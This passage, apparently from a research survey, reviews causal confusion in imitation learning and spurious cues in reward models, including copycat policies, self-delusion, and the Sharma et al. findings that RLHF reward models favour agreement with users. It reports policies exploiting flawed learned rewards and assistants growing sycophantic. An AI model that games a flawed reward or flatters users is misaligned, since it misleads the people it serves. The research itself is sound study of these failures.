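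The method also needs each feature to represent a separate factor, so that a graph can exclude the light and keep the pedestrian. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three features, the score after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165 (closer to zero is better). *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) drops this requirement, but instead assumes that each dimension of the observation keeps the same meaning from one step to the next.

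### How an agent's own past actions become cues

In all five tasks, the planted cue was the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that this one cue accounts for many of the reported cases of causal confusion. They called this the copycat problem, and others call it latching or inertia.

An agent learns to repeat the expert's last action only if the expert's actions change rarely and the agent can work out the previous action from what it sees. A driver at a red light brakes in every frame until the light turns green. A policy that repeats the last action gets every frame right except the one where the driver pulls away, and on the road it would wait at the light forever. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that leaving past actions out of the input doesn't prevent this,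 because two consecutive camera frames show whether the car is moving.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying of past actions in six simulated robot tasks by training a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions. In every task, the cloned policy was easier to predict than the expert. The network's squared error on the clone was about a third of its error on the expert for a running robot called HalfCheetah, and about a fortieth for a humanoid. This doesn't prove copying by itself, because a clone that merely smoothed out randomness in the expert would also be easier to predict. But the clones that were most predictable relative to their experts also tended to score worst, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

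Wen and colleagues trained a second network to guess the previous action from the policy's internal features and the current action, and penalized the policy when the guess was correct. This removes only the information about the previous action that the current action doesn't already provide. Removing all information about the previous action would work poorly, because the right action is usually the same as the previous one. Hiding the date from an assistant has the same drawback of removing useful information. The method improved performance significantly across their tasks and required only recorded demonstrations.

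### The dispute over the diagnosis

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that these failures happen but reject the causal explanation. They attribute the failures to covariate shift, a change in the distribution of a learner's inputs, which here is caused by feedback. The policy relies on a feature that predicts the expert's actions well, but its own mistakes alter that feature and lead the policy into situations missing from the expert's demonstrations. For example, if a car brakes once by mistake, the policy receives that recent braking as an input and keeps braking.

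Their argument is that in the earlier experiments the learner could see everything that mattered. In that case the expert's response to a situation is the same whether the situation arose naturally or somebody set it up:

$$P(a \mid do(s)) = P(a \mid s).$$

Plain cloning would recover the expert's policy and give the brake light no weight if it had unlimited data covering every combination of features and a model that could represent that policy. The failure must therefore come from too little data or too limited a model, which matches the result for preference learning. In the invented recording, however, only two frames in 1,000 separate the light from the driver's real reasons.

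Small errors can compound because a policy's actions affect the situations it faces next. If a cloned policy errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations the expert encounters, its extra loss over $T$ steps is guaranteed only to be at most $T^2\epsilon$. If an expert can label the situations the learner reaches, this bound improves to $T\epsilon$ when the loss is one per wrong action. With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes, respectively.

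Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. If the model can represent the expert's policy, more data is enough. If it can't, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally, recorded demonstrations and a simulator suffice. If it can't and the learner reaches situations the expert never visited, training requires continued queries to the expert. They also found that plain cloning nearly matched the expert on most standard benchmarks, and they report reasonable results from repeating earlier experiments, including those of de Haan and colleagues, with stronger optimization and different models. However, their published scores are for the standard tasks, so they don't settle how well cloning works when the previous action is added to the model's input.

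The two sides disagree less than they seem to. De Haan and colleagues also describe the failure as an effect of distribution shift, and Spencer and colleagues concede that a truly hidden cause would hurt performance even with unlimited data.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) study models that imitate an expert who knows something they don't. Suppose an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that box. A sequence model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks at random. It then predicts with certainty that it will win, because it treats its own action as evidence of what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

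The paper's larger example has five slot-machine arms. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose the model pulls an arm at random and wins nothing. The probability it assigns to that arm being best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the model treats the pull as the expert's, the pull is six times as likely if this arm is best than if any other arm is, while the missing payout is only a third as likely. The odds in favor of this arm over each other arm therefore double, and its probability rises to 33% despite the loss. In two of the three runs shown, the model settled on a wrong arm. When the calculation used only the payouts as evidence, and not the model's own pulls, all three runs found the best arm.

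The two accounts differ on whether more data and a better model would help. If the learner sees everything the expert used, more varied demonstrations and a better model should eventually fix the problem. If the expert knew something hidden from the learner, Ortega and colleagues predict that the bias will remain regardless of the amount of data or the expressiveness of the model. Expert labels on the learner's own behaviour should help in both cases, so the success of DAgger, which uses such labels, doesn't show which account is right.

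*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with a similar five-armed machine. The learner was given the expert's exact policy and the exact rules of probability, so neither scarce data nor a weak model could explain its errors. At some noise levels, the learner that treated its own pulls as the expert's still repeated its first random choice indefinitely, and was right one time in five even after 2,000 steps. The learner that discounted its own pulls matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Self-delusion is therefore a separate mechanism from a shortage of data. Swamy and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the covariate-shift paper, nevertheless regard covariate shift as a consequence of self-delusion.

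More recent evidence supports the other mechanism. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on tasks where the history contained all the necessary information. In one, the robot had to type a fixed seven-digit code and remember how far it had got. Training the policy to also predict how many buttons had been pressed made its count more accurate on new expert recordings, but cut its success rate from 55.5% to 19.0% because the count went wrong on the robot's own, less tidy histories. The researchers conclude that the main limit is that the demonstrations cover so few of the possible histories. They therefore show the policy only a few key moments, such as each button press, which a vision-language model picks out. On four real-robot tasks, this method's success rate was 70% higher than the best alternative's.

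So the same symptom has at least two causes. Both may affect a real car, because the driver may hear a horn that the camera misses and the recordings contain few emergencies. The results from Grand Theft Auto don't separate the two causes.

### Remedies and what they assume

Trial runs and a patient expert are hard to get when the policy drives a car. Later methods do without one or both, but they rely on assumptions instead.

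Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use the fact that researchers can usually choose where a demonstration starts. If they set the starting state at random, nothing earlier can have influenced both that state and a nuisance feature. Their algorithm masks a feature unless it finds a part of the starting state that is statistically related both to that feature and to the expert's next few actions. With unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm is guaranteed not to mask anything the expert uses. This assumes that causal relations stay the same over time, that the expert attends only to features that reflect the underlying state and reacts within a fixed number of steps, and that the probabilities vary smoothly.

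The researchers tested the masked policy on balancing a pole on a cart and on steering a two-jointed arm, with the previous action encoded as a coloured square or a moving dot. It did far better than plain cloning on both tasks. It performed almost as well as a policy whose cue the researchers had covered by hand, although a gap remained for the arm, probably because the image features did not separate cleanly.

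Hidden causes need different tools. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish what the expert knows and the data omit from noise that the expert can't see either. In their airline example, staff set profit margins with seasonal demand in mind, but fluctuating operating costs also move the recorded prices. They model the recorded action as

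$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t,$$

where $u^o_t$ is the expert's private knowledge and $u^\varepsilon_t$ the noise. Plain cloning absorbs the noise wherever it correlates with the history $h_t$. Economists deal with this problem through an instrumental variable, something that is related to the situation but not to the noise. Here the instrument is the history up to $k$ steps earlier, and the learned policy $\pi_h$ has to satisfy

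$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0.$$

This works if the noise simply adds to the action and dies out within $k$ steps, and the researcher knows $k$ or an upper limit on it. Longer-lasting noise weakens the method because the old history is then less informative about the present. The method outperformed earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks, but it can't recover the expert's private knowledge, only the best guess that the history allows.

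The most recent of these methods, from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, July 2026), handles much longer tasks. The experiment puts a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing. The imitator has a compass that the wind disturbs, so the compass correlates with the expert's turns as long as the wind behaves as it did in the demonstrations. Given a diagram of what causes what, the method identifies which variables are safe to use and drops the compass. To keep this feasible over a thousand steps or more, it does the calculation for a short window and reuses the result. This assumes that hidden influences are brief and that the causal structure never changes. The method then feeds the safe variables to SQIL or IQ-Learn, two existing algorithms that combine expert recordings with the agent's own practice.

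The table gives success rates, in percent, after the hidden conditions changed. In the humanoid mazes, ground tremors and a vibration sensor replace the wind and the compass.

| Task | Expert | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Causal cloning | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
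| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

The gap is very large in the ant mazes but disappears in the hardest one, where even the expert rarely succeeds. Before the hidden conditions changed, the versions with and without the compass or sensor earned nearly the same returns, so a trial run under the original conditions would not have revealed the problem either. The researchers supplied the diagram, which already showed that the compass was not a cause. The experiment therefore shows how much a correct diagram helps, but not how to find one.

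As of 2026, no method removes causal confusion using only recorded demonstrations unless it also makes an assumption about the source of the confusion. Wen and colleagues had to name the cue in advance, and Swamy and colleagues argue that any strong guarantee against latching requires interaction with the environment. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, penalize features whose relation to expert behaviour changes between settings, so they need data from several settings in which the cue's relation to that behaviour differs.

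### What carries over to human choices

A rater who picks the shorter of two replies usually doesn't change the next prompt, and doesn't change the date. A reward model's errors therefore don't affect its later inputs while it scores a fixed set of replies, so the copycat problem doesn't arise and mistakes don't grow with the square of the number of steps. An assistant that had learned "December means short" might give bad replies to many users, but one bad reply would not cause the next. Some of the remedies also can't be applied directly, because separate comparisons have no earlier steps to serve as an instrument. The closest equivalent to choosing the starting state is handing out the December instruction sheet at random.

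Causal confusion can also occur without feedback. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. The demonstrations showed both movements equally often, but each appeared mostly with a different background colour, and the policy learned to rely on the colour. The robot's actions never changed the background, so it was a context cue much like the date. The researchers traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background, and reached 84% success after rebalancing the data.

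The problem of hidden reasons carries over as well. In the December example, the instruction sheet plays the part of the expert's private knowledge.

The feedback loop reappears when a policy trains against the reward model, because the policy's own replies then determine what the reward model scores. This can lead to reward misidentification, in which a reward predicts held-out choices well but produces bad behaviour. The loop also reappears in conversation, because an assistant's earlier replies become part of its input. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that it's tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again because it treats its own first answer as evidence. By their analysis, the effect should be small when the user's messages make the hidden facts clear and large when the messages are ambiguous.

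## Experiments with reward models trained on simulated preferences

In most of these experiments, a program replaces the human rater. It calculates a known "true" reward for two recordings of a robot or game character and picks the one with the higher reward. Researchers can then train a policy on the reward learned from these choices and use the true reward to measure how good the policy actually is.

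### High accuracy and low success

Tien and colleagues ran this experiment on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot has to feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch on the patient's arm. To get recordings of varying quality, they replaced some, all or none of an expert policy's actions with random ones. Comparing every pair among 324 recordings gave 52,326 preferences with no labelling errors. The reward model's input included everything the true reward depended on.

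The table compares a policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success: learned / true reward | Score under the learned reward: learned / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% / 83% | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% / 99% | 277.2 / 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% / 97% | 16.6 / 10.3 |

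A policy can also do badly because reinforcement learning failed to find behaviour that earns a high reward. The last column rules this out, because the good policy scored lower under the learned reward than the bad one on all three tasks. A better optimizer would therefore not have found the good policy. In contrast, reinforcement learning did fail on HalfCheetah, a running robot. With the same number of preferences, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 33% of the time, against 86% for the policy trained on the true reward. But the learned reward gave the worse policy 191 points and the better one 816, so the reward was sound.

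### What the learned rewards got wrong

The feeding failure came from a feature that does matter, the spoon's distance from the mouth. Let $d$ be the spoon's position along a line through the patient's head, with the mouth at zero, negative values in front of it and positive values behind. In simplified form, the true and learned rewards were

$$r(d) = -|d|, \qquad \hat r(d) = d.$$

The true and learned rewards are identical in front of the face. Both give −20 to a spoon 20 cm in front of the mouth and 0 to a spoon at the mouth. But 20 cm behind the mouth, the true reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20. In almost all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the preferences rarely distinguished the two functions. The policy trained on the learned reward moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

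In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance between the arm's tip and the target and on the force the motors use. In the recordings, reward happened to correlate slightly with joint speed, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected how it ranked the recordings, but during reinforcement learning the robot folded its arm and spun so fast that the small weight produced a very high score. The reward model had correctly ranked a recording of a folded arm below one of a successful reach.

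Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, drastically improved performance on the Reacher task. The policy did worse the more of these inputs the researchers left in. Removing them did not help on the feeding task, because the reward model had misused a relevant input.

Itch scratching was harder. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model received all these quantities but did not learn to combine them. It gave weight to the movement of two arm joints instead, and the robot waved the end of its arm in circles near the itch. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network picks up simple correlations that hold throughout a recording, which keeps it from learning a rule with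 many conditions.

### More data, larger models, noise and hidden causes

Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 preference pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. On the same three data sets, success on Reacher rose from 4% to 5% to 10%, and itch scratching never got above about 1%.

Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. In one comparison, the researchers measured how far two learned rewards were from the true one, with zero meaning equivalent. The larger network was slightly closer on situations like those in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on situations that the policy reached during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

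Noise in the labels had a similar effect. In one test, the simulated rater chose according to the Bradley–Terry model and so sometimes picked the worse recording. Fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, and accuracy on held-out pairs was no lower than with perfect labels, but the resulting policy was far worse. In theory, such raters should not lead a model to rely on irrelevant features, but this holds only if the data is unlimited and the model is flexible enough.

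Hiding a cause of the preferences from the reward model hurt performance the most. When the reward model's inputs left out what happened to the food, feeding success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so only the reward model needed it. The 97% success rate is much higher than the 60% in the main experiment, so the failure with signed distance does not occur in every run of this task.

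Two natural remedies also failed. The researchers used a second network to recognize situations unlike the training data and penalized the policy for entering them. The policy exploited that network's errors too and did even worse. The researchers also collected new preferences on the policy's own behaviour over 50 rounds, but the reward model still produced poor policies despite its high test accuracy.

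### Why held-out preferences give so little warning

A more recent experiment found the same gap with human labels. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, compared 300 pairs of clips of a simulated robot arm opening a drawer, without knowing which clip had the higher true reward. A reward model trained on one author's labels was 97% accurate on held-out pairs. To plan each step, the robot generated 256 variations on the plan of a policy cloned from demonstrations, scored them with this reward model, and executed an average weighted towards the best scores. When most of the weight was on the top-scoring plans, the robot opened the drawer in none of 20 runs. The cloned policy alone and the same planner with the true reward each opened it in 10 out of 10.

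Held-out pairs are a poor test of a reward model used for planning because they resemble the training data, while a planner compares many small variations on one plan. In another setting, with 500 synthetic labels, the reward model was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value. For a hopping robot, the model's scores barely correlated with the true reward on the labelled data (0.08) but correlated well on the candidates (0.66).

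The human labels probably failed because the author could not tell 55 of the pairs apart. When the researchers ordered every pair by its true reward, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs, and it did so again after they dropped 55 pairs at random. It never opened when they used only the 245 pairs the author could decide, even though those pairs were also ordered by true reward. The planner needed the order of the close pairs, which were the hardest for a human to judge.

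This failure doesn't clearly involve a spurious cue, and the only human raters were the two authors. It does show that errorless simulated labels don't cause the gap between accuracy and performance. Unlike Tien and colleagues, Bakshi and Bose got better results when they labelled the optimizer's own behaviour. The drawer opened in 8 of 10 runs when half of the 500 synthetic labels covered the planner's own attempts, and in 11 of 20 when none did.

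### Cues that researchers add on purpose

The misleading correlations in these tasks were by-products of how the researchers made the recordings. Other researchers deliberately added a cue to the preference data, as de Haan and colleagues did with demonstrations, and later removed or reversed it.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated a robot that should handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. A standard reward model working from camera images ranked 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly, but only 16.7% after the researchers swapped the colours. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model ranked pairs by colour alone and the swap reversed every ranking. The accuracy of a model given numerical measurements instead of images fell from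 98% to 54%.

The researchers also tested background colour. In one pushing task, the better recordings had a blue background and the worse ones a grey one, and accuracy was 23% after the colours were swapped. The background differed between the two options in a pair, so, unlike a date, it was not a context cue.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks to study spurious cues. "Offline" means the reward model learns from a fixed set of recordings. In three of the tasks, the character carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Good recordings end with the character standing still at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water, which the character can produce by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal has a usual position or colour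 in 90% of the training environments but not in the test.

Their remedy, IMPEC, makes each question to the rater more informative. It picks the recording whose rank would reveal most about the reward and asks the rater to place it in a sorted list. It then derives every pairwise comparison the list implies. A list of 30 recordings with no ties yields 435 comparisons.

IMPEC had a higher average return than standard training on all six tasks, such as 17.7 against 8.7 on a task with lava to avoid. But with five runs per task, only one of the six differences was statistically convincing (p = 0.01, with the others between 0.08 and 0.37). Much of the difference arose because standard training learned the wrong goal altogether more often. In a separate set of 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and standard training six times.

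Standard training became as consistent as IMPEC when it had ten times as many labelled pairs. That ratio overstates IMPEC's advantage, because half of IMPEC's questions were used for sorting, so standard training required the rater to answer only five times as many questions in total. More data of the same kind could help here because the link between cue and goal had exceptions, unlike in the cube experiment, and a larger data set contains more of them.

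### When the reward is right but the policy learns the wrong goal

A policy can also follow a cue even though its reward is correct. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts on the left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal.

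Counting coins can hide the problem, because an agent that runs right will bump into many of them. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of the changed levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to collect them anywhere.

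Reward misidentification, the failure in the feeding task, looks similar to a policy learning the wrong goal from a correct reward. A researcher can tell the two apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward used in training. The spinning arm gets a high score, so its reward is wrong. The character that runs past the coin scores nothing, so its reward is right and the policy has learned the wrong goal. HalfCheetah also scored low, but in the environment where it had trained, which points to incomplete training.

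The same check would work for an assistant trained with RLHF that writes curt replies every December. If its reward model scores the curt replies above fuller ones, the reward model is at least partly the cause. If the reward model scores them lower, the policy learned to write them some other way.

### Planted cues in language models

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) tests reward models on finding the odd one out in a list of five foods, such as an apple among four desserts. If most of the foods in every training list are desserts, the rule "not a dessert" works as well as finding the odd one out. The researchers trained on one category of food and tested on another, for all 20 pairings of five categories. Accuracy averaged 31.8%, compared with 20% for guessing.

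Results ranged from 9% to 71%, and the two highest came from models trained on vegetables and tested on fruit, or the reverse. Perhaps those models had learned to reject fresh produce in general. Wu and Choudhury think the shortcut probably caused the poor results, but overall accuracy cannot distinguish it from a plain failure to generalize. Lists of four fruits and one dessert would help distinguish the two, because a model following "not a dessert" should almost never pick the dessert.

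Their own method, DIAL, also trains on unlabelled lists from the new category and reached 55.9%. They acknowledge that it could still learn the shortcut. If the training lists hide a vegetable among fruits and the new lists hide a fruit among vegetables, the model could learn to treat the new vegetables like the old fruits and keep the rule "not a fruit".

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three training methods on Llama models of three sizes: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates the preferred replies; DPO; and KTO, which learns from replies labelled individually as good or bad. They built nine data sets with an irrelevant pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. In one, the correct answers to questions about a passage contained a date and the incorrect ones did not. The date was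 part of the reply, so this did not test whether models respond to the day someone asks.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three model sizes, as the pattern's share of the data rose from 10% to 90%. It omits two instruction-following tasks on which most scores were close to zero.

| Task and pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage: certain words in correct answers | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
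| Passage: date in correct answers | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Passage: answer always late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Passage: preferred reply is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Maths: certain words in correct solutions | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
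| Instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, with DPO and KTO stronger in maths and SFT stronger on passages. DPO never lost more than three percentage points, but this may be because it was trained less. SFT used a learning rate nearly seven times as high and went through the data three times instead of once. DPO's passage scores are all between 28% and 31%, as one would expect if training had barely changed the models. The experiments also had no run without the pattern. The largest drop, for "no answer", is hardly evidence of a spurious cue, since a model trained mostly on examples that reward "no answer" would be expected to stop answering.

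Task accuracy can also fail to reveal a cue's influence, since a model that adds a needless date to a correct answer may still get full marks. A more direct test is to make the cue point to a wrong answer. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) reports such a test on Qwen3-8B, trained with DPO on 8,000 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained a cue that always marked the correct option, so every label was right. The researchers then moved the cue to a wrong option and checked whether that option got the highest score.

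The result depended on $\beta$, which sets how strongly the model is tied to the reference model. At $\beta = 0.05$, the model ranked the wrong option first 80.9% of the time when it was marked with the cue, and 6.0% of the time without a cue. At 0.1 the figures were 61.9% and 14.0%. At 0.5 both were 17.3%, so the cue had no measurable effect. This decline agrees in direction with the formula from Moya and colleagues, in which a cue's weight is inversely proportional to $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ may not solve the problem, because a high $\beta$ also limits how much the model learns about the right answers. Shuieh and colleagues also used DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, so their milder results are probably partly due to how they measured reliance on the cue, as well as to the different cues and training.

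Researchers can plant a cue in preference data to show that a particular pattern changes a model's behaviour. This does not show how common such patterns are in real preference data, because the researchers choose how often the cue appears and usually make it far more reliable than an accidental one would be.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to ordinary practice. It uses preference pairs in which one model wrote every preferred reply and another wrote every rejected one, with no planted cue. During DPO, the policy became better at separating preferred from rejected replies without a corresponding improvement in quality. This pattern did not appear when the pairs came from a larger pool of models and a separate model acted as judge. The researchers infer that the single pair of models left systematic signals in the data beyond the intended preference.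 The evidence is indirect, but it fits what the theory predicts for pairs built this way.

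## Tests of human preference data and of reward models

Ordinary preference data contain no planted cue, so researchers have to infer from raters' choices which features correlate with winning. One such feature is agreement with the user. Suppose one user calls a poem wonderful, another calls it dreadful, and both ask for a comment. The reply "It's a fine poem" agrees with the first user and contradicts the second. If raters reward agreement, the same reply wins or loses depending on who asked, which makes agreement a context cue in the strict sense.

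### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public HH-RLHF data set. For each pair of replies, GPT-4 judged which had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with beliefs that the user had stated or implied. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which the gap between two replies' scores is a weighted sum of these judgements.

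The fitted model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was correct on about 72%, so the 23 features seem to be a fair summary of what is predictable in these choices.

Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply won. Truthfulness also helped a reply win. The effects were modest, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points with everything else equal. When the researchers left out a sixth of the data or hid one of the features, the ranking of the predictors shifted slightly, and in some runs an authoritative tone predicted choices better than agreement did.

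Agreement therefore helps predict choices beyond the other features on the list, so training should give it weight. Agreement is not always spurious, since a vegetarian who asks for a recipe should get a vegetarian one. The regression adjusts for truthfulness only as GPT-4 judged it, so if GPT-4 missed some errors, the estimated effect of agreement could include part of the effect of truthfulness.

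Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement with users. They used a language model to assess whether each user claim was valid and to rate each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On two sets of test examples, the model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched human judgements about 92% and 93% of the time. They applied this method to HH-RLHF, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a newer data set with raters from five countries.

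The table gives percentages of pairs. The gap is the percentage in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5 | 28.4 | 15.8 |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6 | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9 | 19.8 | 14.3 |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
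| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is in the same range as the earlier regression result, although it doesn't adjust for other features.

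The lower rows matter more for the question of irrelevant cues. In HH-RLHF, raters rewarded agreement much more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral question. In Chatbot Arena, they rewarded it more when the user was wrong about a moral question. Some of these rows may rest on little more than a hundred pairs, so I would not rely on any single figure.

The three data sets also differ in how people chose. HH-RLHF raters picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves, Chatbot Arena visitors voted on replies to their own requests, and Community Alignment was designed to record diverse values. Any of these differences could explain the gaps, as could the mix of claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data give little support to the idea that people generally prefer flattery. They add that a data set full of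 valid claims can reward agreement for a good reason and still teach a model to link agreement with reward more broadly. This would happen if the model can't tell valid claims from invalid ones and so uses agreement as a proxy for validity.

Developers increasingly use a language model as the judge, and the judge's instructions can also push the trained model toward inappropriate agreement. The same researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a model judge favour agreement. They then trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning against scoring instructions that either emphasized or suppressed these values. Emphasizing them raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. Values drawn at random moved the rate in both directions, so the increase shows a possible effect of badly chosen instructions rather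 than the usual effect of instructions.

### From raters' choices to a reward model

Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2. This reward model was itself trained partly on the HH-RLHF comparisons. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. For 95% of the misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a correction with no explanation. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

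This was a severe test, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts. It also doesn't isolate the user's belief as the cause. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions, so the agreeing replies did not flatter them, and they may have failed to spot a well-written falsehood. The reward model may have failed in the same way. Comparing the same two replies in a conversation where the user had expressed no opinion would have separated the two explanations.

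Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise arguments that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers sampled up to 32 replies from another model and kept the one with the highest score, the chosen replies repeated such mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which suggests that earlier training stages also contributed.

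### Telling a reward model who is asking

A tester can add a line about the user to the prompt and see how a reward model responds. The score of a single reply is not enough, because any shift may lie in the part that depends on the prompt alone and cancels in comparisons. A proper test needs two replies, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and two versions of the prompt, $x$ and $x'$:

$$\big[r(x',y_1) - r(x',y_2)\big] - \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big].$$

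If this quantity is zero, the line about the user makes no difference to the comparison.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, collected 127 questions, 77 from opinion surveys and 50 about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a single answer to each question without any information about the user. Each of three reward models then scored every answer seven times, once with no profile and once with each of six psychological profiles placed before the question.

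The table shows how much two of the profiles changed the scores, measured in Cohen's $d$ (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation). Values above 0.8 conventionally count as large.

| Reward model | Distressed user | Driven user |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| DeBERTa-RM | −1.08 | −1.11 |
| Skywork-8B | −1.12 | −1.02 |

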